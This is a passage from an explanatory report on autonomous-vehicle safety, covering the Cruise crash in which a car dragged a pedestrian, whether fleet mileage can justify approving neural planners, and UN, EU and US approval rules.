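| −0.3 s | Car classifies the woman as a pedestrian for the last time | Object tracking |
| 0 s | Impact at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), which the car classifies as a side impact | Speed, collision detection |
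| 1.78 s | Car stops | Speed |
| 1.83 s | Car starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) | Speed, acceleration |
| 3.8 s | Left front wheel spins | Wheel speed |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow | System mode |
| 8.8 s | Car stops for good | Speed |

The car was meant to pull over after some crashes to get out of traffic. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that led it to pull over here instead of making an emergency stop. The car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. The second error occurred partly because the car's bodywork largely hid her from the lidar at the moment of impact.

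The sensors had recorded enough to suggest that something was wrong. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was a design shortcoming of the kind ISO 21448 covers. Unlike most of the collisions in the DiffusionDrive study, it was a perception failure with working sensors.

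The fallback then made the harm worse. The car waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving again, and Koopman argues that it should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff to do so. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

Exponent could explain the manoeuvre in this detail partly because the car's software produced named intermediate results, such as "side impact". With an end-to-end planner that logged no such label, an investigator could see from the speed data that the car stopped and moved off again, but would have to run experiments to find out why. Even with these labels, the timeline alone does not show how much each error mattered. To test this, an investigator could replay the moment after the first stop with only the impact type corrected, then only the car's position, then both, and check each time whether the car still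 pulls over.

The public version of Exponent's report also has gaps. For example, redactions hide which way the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan struck her. The law firm Quinn Emanuel separately reviewed how Cruise had informed officials, and Cruise (2024) filed that review with a California regulator. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but a forensic review could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown the California Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the crash.

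### How much evidence is enough for approval

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a car on the road before there is a crash to reconstruct. One view is that they should be able to approve it on enough evidence of good driving, even if nobody can explain the network. The other is that without insight into how the network decides, they cannot bound what it may do under an untested fault.

The case for behavioural evidence is strongest for the overall crash rate. That rate includes the effects of every fault, even those that nobody has thought of, in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US rate. By the rule of three, a system that drives 300 million miles without one is no worse, with 95% confidence. A large fleet can cover this distance quickly. In a post that NHTSA quotes in its letter, Tesla claims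 that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which would make 300 million miles in 35 hours. (Those miles are not all on FSD, and FSD's miles have a supervising driver, so they are poor evidence for a driverless car.)

Road driving also provides evidence about individual faults. At an average of 30 mph, 300 million miles take 10 million hours. If a camera freezes once every 10,000 hours, there will be 1,000 freezes across the fleet. If none leads to a fatal crash, the risk of a fatal crash per freeze is at most about 0.3%. Supporters of this view can add that explanations of neural planners are still unreliable.

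The other side can accept this arithmetic but object that it assumes future faults will resemble past ones. A fault that occurs once in 10 million hours would appear about once in the same 300 million miles, which provides almost no evidence of how the planner responds to it. This matters little while the fault stays rare. But if a bad software update froze the front cameras of a million cars on the same morning, the fault would become common, and the good record would give no useful upper limit on the number of crashes.

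Understanding the network could close this gap, as it may for faults in iPAD's unused rear camera. Elimelech makes a related point in The Brighter Side of News, that failure statistics can be used to estimate how likely another failure is but not to explain a specific error. Tesla, however, uses its mileage to support the claim, in the same post, that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". No amount of mileage can support that claim, because the fleet has hardly encountered the rarest scenarios.

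Which side is right depends on whether the faults a car will meet are like those in the evidence. For common problems such as dirt and glare, a developer can collect enough cases to show this, so behavioural evidence should be sufficient. Behavioural evidence is not sufficient for rare faults that could strike many cars at once, but current methods can seldom provide the insight that the other side wants. A more practical requirement is a separate monitor with a simple fallback that engineers can analyse without understanding the planner. Both real cases show that the monitor and fallback need testing too, because Tesla's monitor often gave no timely warning and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while carrying out its fallback.

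### What the rules require

UN rules, which the European Union and many other countries apply, require vehicles to be approved before sale. One of these rules, Regulation 157, covers systems that drive in a motorway lane without constant supervision. The manufacturer has to document how the system detects and responds to failures, and an approval authority audits the documents and tests the car. The authority must simulate a failure in at least one unit, but it does not test several units failing at once, such as a camera and a lidar.

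Regulation 157 also requires a recorder that logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and severe failures. This helps establish whether the driver or the system was driving, but a silent fault leaves no failure entry. The time stamps are in whole seconds, which is coarse given that, in the car-following example, a freeze of 2.5 s is harmless and one of 3 s causes a crash.

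UN Regulation 171, which covers assistance systems with a supervising driver, requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement and the manufacturer to keep monitoring the system's safety after approval. UN working groups have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

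The EU also has its own regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426. It requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests in a range of traffic scenarios, and safety reports once the cars are in use. EU law also lets a member state provisionally approve new technology that existing rules don't cover, if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. The Dutch authority provisionally approved FSD in April 2026. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Denmark and Belgium have too, and Digital Trends expects an EU-wide vote in December 2026 at the earliest.

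The United States does not require federal approval before a car is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but do not test how well a neural network plans. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns one such case, the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals that Tesla certified itself. Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of the certification the same day. NHTSA also requires manufacturers to report certain crashes and can order a recall if it finds a defect. States such as California issue their own permits for driverless cars.

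None of these rules makes approval depend on explaining how a neural planner chose its path. A European authority can ask before approval how the car detects a frozen camera and what it does next, and can test the answer. In the United States, a federal investigator will usually ask the same questions only after a car with a frozen camera has crashed.
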